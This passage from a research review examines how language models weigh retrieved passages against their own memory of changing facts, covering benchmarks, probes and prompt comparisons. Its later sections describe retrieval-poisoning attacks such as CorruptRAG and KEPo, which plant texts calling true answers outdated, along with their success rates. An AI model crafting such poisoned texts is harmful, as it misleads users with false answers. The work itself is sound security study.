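In another test, the passage came with a date label, such as a statement that the retrieved text was from 2023. On changed facts with true passages, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about whether the fact could change in 28.1% of cases without a label, 35.6% with a 2023 label and 20.2% with a 2025 label. For Qwen-3-8B, the shares were 20.5%, 27.0% and 11.1%. On stable facts with false passages, neither model did so in more than 1.5% of cases under any label.

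Surprisingly, the 2025 label reduced this reasoning, even though it marked the passage as newer than the model's memory. Perhaps a clearly current passage seems to need less justification. The 2023 label may have prompted more discussion because it conflicted with a passage about events in 2025. Wallat and colleagues reported how these labels affected the reasoning, but not how they affected the answers.

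Wallat and colleagues also moved both the current date and the dates in the passages into the future. Qwen-3-8B reasoned about mutability slightly less often after a shift of one year, but more often after shifts of five and ten years. The increase therefore appeared only when the gap between the model's memory and the present was much larger than models normally face.

### Two benchmarks with opposite answers

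Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether text in the context displaces changing facts more easily than stable ones. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that it does, while *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that changing facts are harder to displace.

Fierro and colleagues classified facts as mutable or stable. They took facts that a model had answered correctly and confidently, replaced each answer with a random one of the same kind, and wrote prompts that began with "Imagine that", stated the new fact, and ended with a sentence to complete. Llama-2 completed the sentence with the new answer for 72.5% of mutable facts and 56.6% of stable facts with a single answer. Four of the other five models showed the same pattern, while the original LLaMA showed the reverse, with 58.8% for the mutable facts and 71.8% for the stable ones.

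Marjanović and colleagues instead used the number of edits to a fact's Wikidata entry as a sign of change. They called facts with no edits static and facts with more than one edit temporal. They gave the models Wikipedia excerpts, either unaltered or with the answer replaced by a similar one. Llama-2 changed its answer to match the excerpt in 78.4% of static cases and 61.0% of temporal ones. Mistral and Qwen2 showed gaps of similar size.

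They also measured how far a passage shifted a model's answers, even if it did not change the top one. They sampled ten answers without the passage and ten with it, and grouped answers that meant the same thing. If this gives R groups without the passage and U groups with it, the coherent persuasion score is

CP = [1 / (R × U)] × Σ KL(p_r, p_u)

The sum runs over every pair of groups, r from the first set and u from the second. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and p is the average distribution over words for the answers in a group. A higher score means the passage changed the answers more. Llama-2 scored 6.87 on static facts and 6.59 on temporal ones.

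In Llama-2's answers about temporal facts, the variation in meaning before the model saw the passage had almost no correlation with the persuasion score (0.003). Marjanović and colleagues suggested that facts with several competing answers in memory are harder to shift, but that would predict a negative correlation. The number of edits did have a modest negative correlation with the score (−0.27).

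To find out why the two studies disagreed, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated both and then applied each study's measures to the other's data. They also fixed an error in the DYNAMICQA code that affected accuracy scores without a passage, but this did not change the study's conclusions. The results for Llama-2 Chat, a model that both studies had used, show the pattern most clearly:

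| Data | Measure | Stable facts | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan | Completed the sentence with the new answer | 38.7% | 52.4% |
| MuLan | Changed its answer to match the passage | 70.4% | 79.5% |
| DYNAMICQA | Completed the sentence with the new answer | 44.3% | 26.6% |
| DYNAMICQA | Changed its answer to match the passage | 72.5% | 57.7% |

For this model, the direction of the result depends on the data, whichever measure is used. The measure matters more for other models. The base version of Llama-2 completed the sentence with the new answer for 55.1% of static facts in DYNAMICQA and 55.8% of temporal ones, so the difference Marjanović and colleagues found nearly disappeared. Dey and colleagues also found that models were more confident about DYNAMICQA's temporal facts than its static ones. This makes the results harder to interpret, because confidence may itself make a model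 resist new text.

The main problem with the DYNAMICQA data is that it treats edits as evidence of change. Both groups contain the same kinds of question, such as who directed a film, which does not change over time. Of the 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had an edit count of only two. Dey and colleagues point out that such edits may be corrections or changes of wording. Shrinivasan and Razniewski likewise found that few Wikidata edits to footballers' teams followed a real move. Many of DYNAMICQA's temporal facts may therefore never have changed.

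MuLan is better evidence about mutability because it sorts facts by kind. But it uses prompts that begin "Imagine that", and a model can go along with a supposition without treating it as true. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a model would rely on a news report.

The MuLan result also depends on the model. Dey and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The version with 4 billion weights completed the sentence with the new answer for 47.4% of mutable facts and 37.7% of single-answer stable ones. In the versions with 1 billion and 12 billion weights, the two rates differed by no more than a percentage point. On DYNAMICQA, context influenced all three sizes more easily when the facts were static. Dey and colleagues concluded that it is still unclear whether context reliably resolves conflicts over changing facts.

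The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison even within one experiment. Given a true passage, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered 93.7% of Wallat and colleagues' questions about stable facts and 63.7% of those about changed facts. To calculate acceptance rates for true passages, they subtracted the model's closed-book score, which left 36.7 points for stable facts and 52.2 for changed ones. By that measure, the model made better use of passages about changed facts.

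### Signals that a fact has gone out of date

Models can recognize to some extent whether a fact is likely to change, even though they have difficulty using that information. Wallat and colleagues asked Qwen-3-14B to rate how changeable the facts in their study were. It gave a high or medium rating to about 80% of the changed facts and 18% of the stable ones. Developers could also leave this judgment to a separate program. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) presents a small classifier that identifies questions whose answers stay the same, along with a set of 4,757 examples in seven languages.

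Fierro and colleagues also found the distinction in models' internal activity. They trained probes to separate mutable facts from stable facts with several answers, such as the countries that border France. The probes were right 74–88% of the time, depending on the model, on kinds of fact that were not in their training data. A classifier given only the words of the question templates was right 60% of the time, so the probes were detecting more than wording.

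These probes detect whether a fact is of a kind that changes. Elbadry and colleagues instead trained probes to detect whether a particular fact had changed since the model's cutoff, a task more open to shortcuts. Their questions named a year, and a fact could have changed since the cutoff only if the question asked about a later date. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the year.

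Before Elbadry and colleagues corrected for this, their probes ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 94–98% of the time. When they used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, the range fell to 83–95%, an average drop of seven points. The drop was 10–14 points in the three models with the latest cutoffs and 2–4 points in the others. In five of the six models, the correction also changed which layer gave the best results, so an uncorrected probe would usually have led researchers to the wrong layer.

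The correction may not remove the whole effect, because a later year still leaves more time for a fact to change. Elbadry and colleagues answer such doubts mainly by noting that the same question triggered the probe in an older model but not in a newer one. But each model had its own probe, and each probe could have learned to predict changes from a different year onward. A stricter test would compare facts that changed with facts that did not, using questions about the same year.

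A related signal has been much harder to detect. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* tested a probe for cases where the weights hold a newer fact but the model's default answer is the old one. On subjects not seen in training, the probe ranked such a case above an ordinary one only 47–66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model had learned about these changes before its cutoff, so the result does not contradict Elbadry and colleagues' finding. But it does mean that a system can't yet rely on a probe to detect when a model's default answer is older than the best one in its weights.

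Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether the signal they found affects what a model answers. They removed it from the internal activity of four models while the models answered questions without a passage. None of Llama-2's 300 answers changed, and 4% to 9% of the other three models' answers did. Strengthening the signal made the models less inclined to give their outdated answers, but it also made most of them less inclined to give correct, current ones. Strengthening it would therefore not give a model a reliable way to tell which of its facts are out of date.

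## How much weaker is resistance to false passages about events after the cutoff?

A model can compare a false report about 2021 with what it learned in training, but it usually has nothing to compare with a report about 2026. In Lai and Huang's FutureBench, five models given an ordinary prompt gave the false answer 34–82% of the time for events before their cutoffs and 81–94% of the time for events after them. Much of this difference seems to come from missing knowledge rather than the date itself.

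### The test

Lai and Huang took the 3,629 questions in FutureBench from a larger collection that Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) built in *TiEBe*. A language model wrote that collection's questions from news articles cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events. In FutureBench, 1,827 questions concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of those five models and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered only this group. All six models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

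For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length. One supports the true answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one leaves the question open. One question asks who Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The true answer is Xavier Becerra, and the false passage names Julian Castro. Each model also answered every question once without a passage.

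The ordinary prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and warned that the passage might be incorrect. If the two disagreed, the models were to give the answer they believed, and they could abstain if neither source was enough. Gemini graded the answers. A second grader, GPT-5.1, agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200, but no human checked the grades.

| Model | False passage, older event: false answer | False passage, event after cutoff: false answer | True passage, older event: true answer | True passage, event after cutoff: true answer |
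|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not run | 71.6% | not run | 71.6% |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted most false passages about older events but few about newer ones. The other three models already gave the false answer about 80% of the time for older events, so their resistance could not fall as far.

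On questions about events after the cutoff, the models did not distinguish true passages from false ones. Without a passage, they answered only 1.3–10.0% of these questions correctly, so nearly all their correct answers came from the passage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed true and false passages equally often. Four models followed the false ones more often, perhaps because Gemini stated the planted answers more plainly. Only o4-mini followed the true ones more often, by 5.7 points.

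Lai and Huang also ran a prompt that told the models to ignore their own knowledge and answer only from the passage. For events after the cutoff, four of the six models adopted false answers at almost the same rate under this prompt as under the ordinary one, which allowed them to disagree with the passage. GPT-5.1's rates, for example, were 92.8% and 92.0%. The other two models adopted false answers less often under the ordinary prompt. The rate was 80.5% instead of 94.8% for o4-mini, and 71.6% instead of 88.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

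### Missing knowledge or a later date?

The two groups contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty as well as date. Almeida and colleagues found that models' recall of events was up to 41 points lower for some countries than for the United States. The mix of countries in their collection also changes over time. Mexico accounts for about 16% of the English questions about 2018–2020 but only 2% of those about 2023–2025. FutureBench uses only part of the collection, so its mix of countries may differ, but that mix could also change over time.

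A better comparison uses questions about older events that a model could not answer without a passage. If the models resist false passages about these events no better than false passages about new ones, not knowing the answer matters more than when the event happened. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer under the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Older event, known | Older event, unknown | Event after cutoff |
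|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 74.1% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% | 80.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-Mini showed almost the same resistance to false passages about unknown older events and about new events. Llama 4 Maverick was slightly easier to mislead about the older ones. Missing knowledge is enough to explain the drop in resistance in these three models.

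Not knowing the events explains only part of the drop in resistance for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. GPT-5.1's false adoption rate was 49 points higher for events after the cutoff than for events before it. Comparing the later events only with older events the model did not know reduces that gap by 34 points, to about 16. For o4-mini, the same comparison reduces the gap by 20 points, from 47 to 27.

Models can also accept false passages about events they know. GPT-4.1-Mini gave the false answer for 74.1% of the older events it had answered correctly without a passage. Other models likewise accepted false passages about birthplaces and other stable facts at high rates.

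Experiments on older facts confirm that familiarity can change resistance without any difference in date. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, and estimated each fact's familiarity from its subject's Wikipedia page views. Each model answered a question, then received a message that said a new source disagreed and gave a different answer in one sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to that answer for 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed ones. GPT-5.5 switched at almost the same rates as Claude, while Gemini 2.5 Flash switched about 95% of the time for both groups. The number of edits to a subject's Wikidata page did not help predict which answers the models would abandon.

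When the models saw the sentence before giving an answer of their own, familiarity mattered much less. Four of the five followed it at least 94% of the time, even for the most-viewed subjects. GPT-5.1 also saw FutureBench's false passages before answering, yet it resisted most of those about events it knew. One likely reason is that FutureBench's ordinary prompt included an instruction to give the answer the model believed, while Jeripity Venkata's prompt for this test did not. Knowledge may therefore help a model resist false claims only when something in the conversation prompts the model to use it.

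Part of what remains for GPT-5.1 and o4-mini may also be hidden knowledge, since a model that fails to answer a question may still have stored the answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the article text before it. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer each of four differently worded questions about it. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first reasoning at length.

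A model that failed to recall Xavier Becerra may still have learned enough to resist a false passage that names Julian Castro instead. It has usually learned nothing that would help it resist a false passage about an event after its cutoff. This would explain why GPT-5.1 resisted more on unknown older events than on new ones, but Calderon and colleagues did not test how stored facts affect resistance to false passages.

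The date itself may also matter, because a model that detects that a passage is about 2026 may reasonably give its own memory less weight. FutureBench can't separate this effect from hidden knowledge or from differences between the questions. A cleaner test would keep the questions fixed and change the model, and Lai and Huang designed the set with this in mind. Many of the events that were too recent for GPT-5.1 fall before Claude Fable 5's cutoff of January 2026. If newer models resist the same false passages much better, the questions themselves can't be the main cause of the weaker resistance. Newer models differ in other ways too, so the test would also need questions about events after both generations' cutoffs.

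Most of FutureBench's newer questions are also a poor test of whether a passage can override a belief, because they ask about particular events for which a model often had no earlier answer. When the passage left the question open, GPT-5.1 abstained on 59.7% of the newer events, compared with 5.3% of the older ones. The other four models that answered both groups also abstained much more often on the newer events. GPT-5.1 could therefore often detect that it had no answer, but this rarely led it to reject a false passage about a newer event, and it gave the passage's answer 92.0% of the time.

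FutureBench is therefore better evidence about how models fill gaps in their knowledge than about how they respond to a claim that something they know has changed. Some questions in the newer group don't concern new facts. One is about which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia from 2018 to 2022, and is in the group only because it comes from an entry for April 2026. Another is about when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, which o4-mini correctly dated to October 2025 without a passage, despite its June 2024 cutoff.

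### Asking a model to check the passage

Lai and Huang's checking prompt included a warning to check the passage, but also made the passage the main basis for the answer. The models were to abstain if the passage seemed unreliable, and could use their own knowledge only to catch obvious errors. The table shows how the results changed from the ordinary prompt, in percentage points.

| Model | False adoption, older events | False adoption, events after cutoff | Accuracy on true passages, events after cutoff |
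|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.9 | −4.4 | −19.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +6.0 | −12.0 | −19.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | +9.5 | −0.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | +32.1 | −0.7 | −8.9 |
| o4-mini | +53.2 | +13.7 | −2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not run | −10.7 | −15.6 |

The checking prompt made every model easier to mislead about older events. Given the false passage about Biden's nominee, o4-mini correctly answered "Becerra" under the ordinary prompt but wrongly answered "Castro" under the checking prompt. Most of the new false answers replaced correct ones. GPT-5.1 adopted 599 false answers that it had not given under the ordinary prompt, and 552 of them replaced correct answers.

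Checking a passage for relevance and consistency does little to catch a well-written falsehood, and the instruction to rely on the passage then makes the model more likely to accept it. The same prompt also made the models less likely to use true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy on true passages about older events fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained.

For events after the cutoff, three models adopted clearly fewer false answers, two barely changed, and o4-mini adopted more. Where models adopted fewer false answers, they nearly always abstained instead, as Llama 4 Maverick did for 239 of the 242 false answers it stopped giving.

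With the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave the false answer 4.4 points less often, but its accuracy on true passages fell by 19.3 points. In all three models that adopted clearly fewer false answers, accuracy on true passages fell by more than the rate of false answers did. When true and false passages are equally common, such a prompt is worth using only if a false answer does more harm than a correct answer does good.

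Lai and Huang compared several prompts on 902 events from December 2025 to April 2026 to see which part of the prompt was responsible. One prompt told the models to prefer the passage to their own knowledge but did not ask for a check. It raised false adoption in all five models that received it, from 82.3% to 97.3% in o4-mini and from 90.7% to 96.7% in Llama 4 Maverick. With the checking prompt, the rate was 95.6% in o4-mini and 79.2% in Llama 4 Maverick. Checking therefore more than offset the instruction to prefer the passage in Llama 4 Maverick, but hardly reduced its effect in o4-mini. The prompts also differ in other wording, so this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of either instruction.

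### Putting the model's knowledge first

Lai and Huang then reversed the priority with a prompt warning the models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that their own knowledge took precedence. The models were to treat the passage as probably wrong if it contradicted their knowledge, and to use it cautiously if they had no knowledge of the topic.

On older events, all five models adopted fewer false answers with the warning prompt than with the ordinary prompt, and their accuracy on true passages changed by less than one point. The rate at which GPT-5.1 adopted false answers fell from 33.1% to 12.9% for events it knew and from 76.4% to 54.1% for events it did not. The warning prompt also restored most of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt, including 546 of the 552 in GPT-5.1.

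Lai and Huang tested the warning prompt on newer events only with o4-mini. On the 902 questions about these events, it cut false adoption from 82.3% to 75.2%, but it also lowered accuracy on true passages by 2.5 points. In another prompt, they told o4-mini to decide on its own answer before comparing it with the passage, and to keep that answer if the two differed. False adoption was 84.1%, no better than under the ordinary prompt.

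Lai and Huang also used a milder prompt that had the models weigh the passage against their own knowledge and prefer their knowledge if the passage seemed wrong. With this prompt, o4-mini's false adoption rate fell to 69.0%, but the other four models' rates stayed within 1.3 percentage points of their ordinary levels. Lai and Huang did not run the prompt with true passages, so it may also have made o4-mini answer correctly less often when the passage was true.

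Knowledge-first prompts suit older events because the model has had a chance to learn the answer. Jeripity Venkata found the same pattern after telling five models to use their own knowledge instead of a document. All five still followed the false document more often for the least familiar facts than for the most familiar ones. The rates were 76.5% and 39.4% for DeepSeek V3, and 55.9% and 27.3% for Llama 4 Maverick, though each group contained only about 33 questions.

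Such a prompt can do harm when a fact has really changed. If a model learned in training that Soto plays for the Padres, the warning prompt would describe a true article about his move to the Mets as probably wrong. FutureBench probably understates this risk, because the model has no old answer to most of its newer questions.

Whether a prompt helps also depends on how many of the passages are true. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show this with a simple score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a share π of passages gives the right answer, the expected score S of any fixed way of handling them is

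S(π) = π·S(1) + (1−π)·S(0)

Here S(1) is the average score when every passage is right, and S(0) is the average score when every passage is wrong. A method that always follows the passage scores well when π is high and badly when π is low. A method that relies mostly on the model's memory avoids many losses from wrong passages but also ignores many right ones.

Applying the formula to o4-mini's results on the newer events gives a rough estimate of when the warning prompt is worth using. If every answer the prompt changed became an abstention, it saves 7.1 points per 100 false passages and loses 2.5 per 100 true ones, so it raises the score only if more than 26% of the passages are false. If a false answer is ten times as bad as a missed true one, the threshold falls to about 3.4%. In the earlier example of ordinary sports reporting, about 5% of reported transfers were false, so the prompt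 would lower the score if both errors counted equally but raise it slightly if false answers counted ten times as much.

Pham and Tran found the same tradeoff in experiments that kept each question fixed and changed only the context. They scored each method as the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the context or let the model decide whether to follow it scored 64 to 72 when the context was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. Two methods that relied first on the model's memory avoided the large negative scores, but scored only 40 and 1 when the context was right.

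Pham and Tran's system weighs what the model knows against an estimate of how often the context is right. It beat the fixed methods when the model had useful knowledge and the context was unreliable. But on 1,000 questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, it scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. Those questions weren't about events after a cutoff, but the same limit applies to such events, because giving a model's knowledge more weight can't help much when it has none.

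### Repeating a claim and holding it

Models in FutureBench were told to give only a final answer, so the results show which claims they repeated, but not whether they would have attributed them to the passage. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) examined this difference in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* by placing false facts in the instructions before a conversation. When the small model Qwen3-8B went along with such a fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Even versions trained to present such facts as their own knowledge did so less successfully for events after the cutoff. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model had no prior knowledge of these events, so it attributed them to the prompt.

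The original model also rarely defended the false facts, and still asserted them after two objections from the user in only 0.6% of conversations. This figure counts only conversations in which the model asserted the fact from the start, so it does not show how often an objection changed the model's answer.

A model that writes "According to this article, Soto has joined the White Sox" tells the reader where the claim came from, while one that writes "Soto plays for the White Sox" presents the claim as its own knowledge. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026), five models received documents that contradicted facts they could reliably recall, and only about a third of their responses mentioned the conflict. For an event after the cutoff, a model may have no conflict to mention, so naming the source may be the only sign to the reader that the claim needs checking.

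## Does calling the old answer outdated add persuasive force?

A false document can state that Juan Soto plays for the Chicago White Sox, or it can add that reports placing him with the Padres are out of date. In several experiments, texts that called the true answer outdated misled models much more often than texts that only stated a false answer. But the texts differed in other ways, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the claim of change.

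### Adding only a date

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of recency by adding dates to passages without changing their text. They used seven models as rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, and a small and a large version of both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For each of 129 search queries, a model first ranked 100 passages. Fang and colleagues then put an invented publication date in front of each passage, from 1926 at the top of the list to 2025 at the bottom, and had the model rank the passages again.

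In the second ranking, the top ten passages had dates that were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of queries. Some passages moved by more than 90 places. Larger models usually changed their rankings less than smaller models from the same developer.

This design probably overstates the preference for new passages. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved into the top ten, for whatever reason, made its average date newer. Ranking the passages again without dates would have shown how much the order changes anyway, but the study had no such control.

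Fang and colleagues also gave four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one, they dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. The choice flipped for 8.9% of pairs with Qwen2.5-72B, 12.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, 21.0% with Llama-3-70B and 25.2% with Llama-3-8B. They never gave the newer date to the passage a model already preferred, so some of these flips may have come from adding text to the passages rather than from how old the dates made them seem.

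Both tests measure only how models rank pages. None of the models had to answer the query, and a model can judge a newer page more relevant to a search without accepting what the page states.

In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked about a fact as of a particular date. One question asked which team the hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The version from August 2024 named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the one from July 2025 named the Boston Bruins. Each version also had a collection date, which records when someone downloaded the page, not when its contents were written.

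Oh and colleagues swapped the collection dates of the older and newer versions without changing the texts or their true dates. One collection date was the day in the question, and the other was the day after. In five open-weight models, accuracy was 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points lower when the older version had the date in the question. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In a smaller test, the swap still lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date.

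The models favored the older page even though the newer one had the later collection date, so a preference for the newest date can't explain this result. The effect persisted when Oh and colleagues used the day before the question instead of the day after. The models seem to have favored whichever page's date matched the date in the question. The swaps had only small effects on two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

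### Stating when an answer stopped applying

A document's date shows when it was written, but not whether its contents still hold. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether models make this distinction, using 50 cases in which official sources showed when old guidance had stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document with two different current dates, one when the guidance was still valid and one after it had been replaced. The model then chose between the old answer and the new one.

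The current date alone changed the answers only slightly. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller versions of both models improved less.

The larger models kept the old answer while it was still valid, so they were not just reacting to a mention of expiry. They seem to have compared the two dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on up to 20 cases per model by copying the model's internal activity at the current date from one prompt into the other. This strongly shifted the model's preference toward the answer that fitted the copied date, whereas copying the activity at the document's own date had almost no effect.

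This is the best evidence that a stated change can have an effect that dates alone do not. But every expiry date was true and gave the model information it needed to answer correctly. The experiment does not show whether a model would accept an invented expiry date as readily, or whether a plain statement of the new answer would have worked as well.

A document can also override a model without claiming to be new. In another of Ahmed and colleagues' tests, outdated documents overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's, though neither model had been told to trust them. The documents supported answers that had once been right, so their influence can't have come from better or newer information.

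### Calling the true answer outdated

Security researchers test RAG systems by planting false texts among the documents the systems search. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that plants a single text stating that the true answer is outdated and that the latest data support a different one. The paper compares it with PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack whose text states the false answer as fact.

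The test of CorruptRAG and PoisonedRAG used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The model received five passages per question, nearly always including the planted one. GPT-4o-mini gave the false answer 97% of the time with CorruptRAG and 69% of the time with PoisonedRAG. The gap was 36 or 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

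The difference was larger when the model had more correct documents. Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question and gave GPT-4o-mini ten passages instead of five. The rate at which the model adopted the false answer fell to 14% with PoisonedRAG but only to 80% with CorruptRAG. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the rate fell from 83% to 1% with PoisonedRAG and from 98% to 74% with CorruptRAG.

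A likely reason is that correct documents can outweigh a plain false statement, whereas a text that calls them outdated gives grounds for ignoring them all. If so, the persuasive force comes from discrediting the other documents, and calling them biased or mistaken might work equally well.

CorruptRAG isn't a pure change claim, either, because its text calls the true answer incorrect as well as outdated. Many of the questions also concern facts that can't change. One asks who hosted and won the first World Cup, and the planted text claims that the latest data favor Brazil over Uruguay. Later events can't change who won that tournament, so a model that considered whether the fact could change would have had good reason to reject the claim.

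Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, repeated the comparison on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, with 921 Natural Questions items. For each question, a plain passage written by a language model and a CorruptRAG text supported the same false answer. This removes one weakness of the earlier comparison, because some false answers are more believable than others.

Korn tested four ways of using retrieved documents. Ordinary RAG gives the model ten passages at once, while an agentic system lets the model run its own searches. A recursive system has the model write programs to examine about 2,600 passages, and a debate system assigns each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The first two columns of figures show false adoption only for questions that the system answered correctly without a planted text, and only when the planted text reached it. The last column gives the difference across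 all questions for which the system received both texts, each in a separate test.

| System | Plain false passage | Text calling the true answer outdated | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.3% | 81.9% | +32.2 |
| Agentic | 14.9% | 43.8% | +30.2 |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% | +8.2 |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% | −1.8 |

The gap between the two texts in ordinary RAG is about as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found, so it is not limited to the 2024 models. Letting the model search for itself made both texts less effective but hardly narrowed the gap. The model may have found more correct documents and then discounted them as outdated.

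In the debate system, claiming that the true answer was outdated had no measurable effect. The copies may have dropped the claim's wording as they exchanged answers. But this version of the system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even without a planted text, so the result is weak evidence that debate protects against such claims.

Of the wrong answers caused by the CorruptRAG text, 34% in ordinary RAG and 63% in the agentic system repeated the text's language about outdated or incorrect sources. A user would then see a false answer and a false explanation of why other sources disagree. The repetition does not prove that this language caused the error, because a model can copy a phrase from a text that it would have followed without that phrase.

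### An invented history

A planted text can also present a false answer as the latest stage of a believable history. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which that history includes the true answer as an earlier stage. This attack is closer to a pure change claim than CorruptRAG is, because it presents the old answer as formerly correct.

Chen and colleagues built the attack for systems that turn documents into a network of linked facts before searching. These systems often miss ordinary planted texts, whose claims have few links to the rest of the network. Some offer a global search, which compares the question with summaries of large groups of facts, and a local search, which looks for individual facts. The table gives the average share of false answers over three sets of questions. GRAG-Poison is an earlier attack on the same type of system.

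| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAG-Poison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

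KEPo had the highest average in every network system, but it had no advantage in ordinary RAG, where the model reads the planted text directly. This suggests that the invented history mainly helps a network system find the false claim. If it made the claim more believable, KEPo should also have done better in ordinary RAG.

Chen and colleagues also found no advantage for CorruptRAG over PoisonedRAG in ordinary RAG, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Korn found advantages of about 30 points. The studies used different questions and may have planted different numbers of texts. PoisonedRAG was designed to plant five texts per question, but Zhang and colleagues limited it to one. If Chen and colleagues kept the original five, the repetition may have made up for not claiming that the true answer was outdated.

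Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the history to see which mattered, using LightRAG and a set of questions about stories. The full text succeeded 50.7% of the time with global search and 63.3% with local search. Removing the part that leads from the true answer to the false one lowered these rates to 33.2% and 46.5%. Removing the part that leads up to the true answer similarly lowered them to 38.7% and 45.4%.

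Without either part, the rates were 29.3% and 36.6%, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's 28.8% and 36.8% on these questions. The history therefore accounts for nearly all of KEPo's advantage over a plain false statement in this test. But the part before the true answer, which does not claim that the answer has expired, mattered about as much as the part that does. Background and links to known facts may matter more than the claim of change. Removing either part also shortened the text, and Chen and colleagues found that short texts were less successful.

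The attack worked about as well when LightRAG used other models to write its answers. With versions of Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, the success rates were 42–58% for global search and 57–76% for local search. These tests did not include the other attacks, so they don't show whether the history gave the same advantage with each model.

### Recency or something else?

Zhang and colleagues deleted single words, such as "latest" or "outdated", from the CorruptRAG text. On Natural Questions, the false adoption rate fell from 97% to between 91% and 94%. For a more fluent version of the text, the rate started at 95% and the deletions changed it by at most two percentage points.

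These small changes show that the attack does not depend on one particular word. Recency may still matter, because a text without "latest" still calls the true answer outdated, and a text without "outdated" still appeals to the latest data. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points is also hard to distinguish from chance. A better test would remove every reference to time while keeping the criticism of the other sources.

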